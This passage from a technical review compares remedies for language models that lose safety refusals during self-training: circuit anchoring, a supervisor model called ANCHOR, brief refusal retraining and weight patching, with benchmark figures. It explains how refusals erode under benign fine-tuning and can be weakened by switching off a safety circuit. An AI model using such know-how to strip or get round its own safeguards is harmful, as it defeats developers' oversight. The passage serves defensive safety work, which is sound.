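### Circuit anchoring

Liu and colleagues designed circuit anchoring specifically for self-training. It penalises changes in the activations that produce refusals and leaves the others free to change. The researchers found these activations using transcoders, small networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They measured how much each feature contributed to refusals on 1,429 prompts from three sources and kept the features that contributed strongly on all three. This "safety circuit" contained 1.2 to 1.8 per cent of the features.

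In a test of whether the circuit affects refusal, switching it off in Llama-3.2-1B lowered the model's refusal rate on AdvBench from 96.2 to 48.7 per cent. Changing the same number of random features had no consistent effect.

During self-training, the method subtracts a penalty from the objective that training maximises. Let $S$ be the circuit, $f_j(x;\theta)$ the activation of feature $j$ on prompt $x$, and $\theta_0$ the original weights. The paper writes the penalty as a KL divergence. If each activation is treated as the mean of a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, the objective becomes

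$$
L(\theta)=L_{\text{self-training}}(\theta)-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_x\sum_{j\in S}\frac{\big(f_j(x;\theta)-f_j(x;\theta_0)\big)^2}{2\sigma^2}
$$

A larger $\lambda$ holds the circuit more firmly in place. With anchoring, all three small models still refused more than 95 per cent of AdvBench requests after 500 steps, compared with 70 to 75 per cent without it. In a 5,000-step run, Gemma-2-2B refused 95.8 per cent with anchoring and 61.2 per cent without. The average skill score was slightly lower with anchoring, at 45.4 instead of 45.8. The researchers also tried a safety reward model as an alternative, but it protected refusal less and reduced the gains in skill.

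These are the best results for any remedy tested in a self-training loop, but over-refusal may be a serious problem. Liu and colleagues report that it stayed "below 18%" on ordinary Alpaca questions. If the true figure is close to 18 per cent, the model refuses about one harmless request in six, which few developers would accept. The paper also gives $\lambda$ as 0.1 in one place and 0.8 in another. When it tested different values on Llama, refusal reached only about 90 per cent at 0.5, so the results above 95 per cent probably used 0.8, the value that goes with the over-refusal figure.

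The paper also offers a mathematical guarantee. If the anchoring penalty, before multiplication by $\lambda$, is at most $\varepsilon$ at the end of training, then the average probability of refusing harmful prompts has changed by at most

$$
C\sqrt{\varepsilon}
$$

where $C$ depends on the size of the circuit and on how strongly the activations affect the output. The guarantee holds only if the penalty really does stay that small, and adding it to the objective doesn't ensure this. The paper doesn't calculate $C$ for a real model, so the limit could be too loose to be useful.

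The proof also assumes that refusal depends mainly on the chosen features. Llama still refused almost half of the harmful requests when the whole circuit was switched off, so other parts of the model must contribute. Training could weaken those parts without increasing the penalty. So even when the penalty is low, a developer still has to count the candidate's refusals before accepting it.

### A second model that supervises the loop

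Shi and colleagues use an outside language model, called ANCHOR, to supervise training. They attached it to Absolute-Zero and to R-Zero, another system in which a model writes tasks and then solves them. ANCHOR reviews each task, plan, line of reasoning and answer, along with the checker's results, and points out errors and risks without supplying solutions. A program then summarises its comments and adds the summary to the system prompt for the next training step.

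The reward stays the same, so ANCHOR affects the weights only by changing what the model writes during training. Because a fixed safety prompt might do this just as well, Shi and colleagues tested one for comparison. The table gives the average rate of harmful compliance across three test sets.

| Starting model | Before | Self-training alone | With a fixed prompt | With ANCHOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
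| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct | 15.6% | 24.1% | 23.5% | 22.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 20.9% | 19.7% | 19.6% | 19.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 18.2% | 21.1% | 19.7% | 16.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct | 13.7% | 15.6% | 15.0% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 20.1% | 16.0% | 14.1% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 19.2% | 12.8% | 11.2% | 7.9% |

Self-training with ANCHOR gave a lower rate than the other two kinds of self-training in every row, but it didn't always prevent a loss of safety. The smallest coding model still ended 6.9 points less safe than it began. The largest gains were for the two base models, but those results provide little evidence about preserving trained refusals. For the Instruct models, ANCHOR lowered the rate by between 0.6 and 4.9 points compared with self-training alone, and the fixed prompt achieved part of that reduction with almost no overhead.

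Skill scores changed by no more than 2 points on average in either direction, and training steps took at most about 16 per cent longer. Reviewing only 30 to 40 per cent of the material gave most of the benefit. The supervisor was a Qwen model, like all the models it supervised, so it may miss some of the same problems they do. A developer who tries this method should use a supervisor from another family and test the candidate without the supervisor's comments in its prompt.

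### Repairing the candidate with a few refusals

A developer can train the failed candidate briefly on refusals instead of repeating the round. Guo and colleagues took Llama and Qwen models that had lost their refusals after 100 Alpaca examples and trained them on 10 safety examples. The harmful compliance rate fell to 0 per cent in both families. For models trained on 5,000 Alpaca examples, they report that 50 safety examples were enough but don't give the remaining rate.

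The repair ran for five epochs with a batch size of 8, or about 10 weight updates for 10 examples and 35 for 50. Such a quick repair fits the paper's interpretation that the model still recognises harmful requests but no longer acts on that recognition.

The repair mostly preserved the skills that remained. In the LoRA models, scores on MMLU, BoolQ and ARC-Easy changed by about 2 points at most. The fully fine-tuned models were less stable. Among those that had started with 10,000 extra refusals, BoolQ accuracy fell by 10.6 points for Llama and 13.0 for Qwen. The repair also did not restore knowledge lost during the benign fine-tuning. The version of Llama with 256 extra refusals had dropped from 66.5 to 30.6 per cent on MMLU, and the repair raised it only to 32.7 per cent.

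Guo and colleagues did not measure over-refusal after the repair, so some of the models at 0 per cent may refuse too many harmless requests. A developer who uses this repair has to include harmless requests with alarming wording in the retest.

### Patches to the weights

A developer can also change the candidate's weights directly, without further training. In their description of the SafeTune library, Seth and colleagues sort more than thirty published methods into four groups, according to what the developer must supply and what comes out:

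| Kind of repair | What the developer needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Patching the weights | The candidate and earlier versions of the model | A new checkpoint within seconds |
| Retraining with a safety constraint | The starting model and the fine-tuning data | A new checkpoint after hours of training |
| Unlearning | Examples to forget and examples to keep | A new checkpoint after further training |
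| Steering activations while the model answers | Data for setting up the steering | A program around the model, with the same weights |

The simplest patch uses the difference between a version of the model with extra safety training and the version from before that training. The developer adds a multiple of this difference to the candidate:

$$
\theta_{\text{patched}}=\theta_{\text{candidate}}+\lambda\,(\theta_{\text{aligned}}-\theta_{\text{base}})
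$$

Other patches change only certain directions, layers or neurons. They may disturb skills less, but only if the developer has correctly identified the ones that safety depends on. Seth and colleagues cite evidence that the weight changes for safety and for skill can't be cleanly separated. The developer can also take a weighted average of the candidate and the reference checkpoint. Goel and colleagues point out that this protects little if the average is close to the candidate, and gives up much of what the training taught if it is close to the reference.

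Steering is a poor fit for self-training because it leaves the damaged weights in place. The deployed model may refuse correctly while steering is applied, but the next round of training would still start from the damaged weights.

Developers can't easily tell which patch works best. Seth and colleagues note that researchers typically test a method on their own damaged model and score it with their own judge. Changing only the judge sometimes reversed the measured effect of Han and Takahashi's patch, the Safety Direction Adapter. SafeTune lets a developer run several methods on the same candidate with the same tests, which is more useful than comparing published scores.

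### Whether a repair lasts

A developer who is preparing one model for release has a strong reason to repair the candidate quickly. The repair needs only ten examples and takes minutes, the candidate keeps what it has learnt, and the developer can confirm the result with the acceptance check. Rejecting the candidate would waste a round of training.

In a self-training loop, the repaired model goes straight into more training of the kind that caused the loss, so refusals that return after 10 weight updates may disappear just as quickly. The closest evidence is the version of Llama with 256 extra refusals, whose harmful compliance rate rose from 0 to 85.7 per cent after fine-tuning on 100 benign examples. A candidate repaired with 10 or 50 refusals has had less safety training than that model and has already lost its refusals once.

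This comparison is indirect because Guo and colleagues did not fine-tune their repaired models again. A second benign round might do less damage, for instance if the model has already adapted to that kind of data. But Seth and colleagues cite a similar failure in unlearning, where light fine-tuning brought back hazardous behaviour that earlier training had removed. Until someone tests this on repaired models, a developer should assume that another round will undo the repair.

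Developers can run that test themselves before accepting a repaired candidate, by training a copy of it for one more round on the usual kind of data and measuring its refusals again. If the copy fails, the candidate may still be fit to deploy, but it is not a suitable starting point for the next round. Developers could then return to the incumbent and change the training.

Another option is to repair the model after every round. This would keep each released version safe if the repairs kept working, but their side effects could build up over successive rounds. Two of the repairs each lowered the BoolQ score by more than 10 points. Training on refusals also does not directly train the model to protect private information or ask permission before acting, so those behaviours could keep getting worse even if the refusal rate looked perfect.

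### Choosing a remedy

The last column of the table lists the problems that each remedy is most likely to cause or miss.

| Remedy | Evidence | Cost | Retest with particular care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding safety examples | With Alpaca, 31.8% harmful compliance fell to about 20–22%, against 5.5% at the start | A few hundred examples | Over-refusal |
| LoRA | Llama-3.1 at 2.4% after 100 examples but 44.8% after 5,000 | No extra training time | Refusal as data build up over rounds |
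| Adaptive regularisation | After mathematics, 1–19%, against 11–29% with ordinary SFT | Up to 17.5% more time and twice the memory | Skill at the task, and refusal scored by a different judge |
| Circuit anchoring | More than 95% of harmful requests refused, against 70–75% without it | Transcoders for the model, and a small loss of skill | Over-refusal, and refusal on other test sets |
| ANCHOR | Harmful compliance 0.6 to 6 points lower than with self-training alone | A second model, and up to 16% more time per step | Refusal without the supervisor's comments |
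| A few refusals after training | 0% after 10 examples | 10 to 35 weight updates | Over-refusal, skills, and refusal after one more round |
| Patching the weights | Few comparisons under the same conditions | Seconds, plus earlier versions of the model | Skills, and refusal scored by more than one judge |
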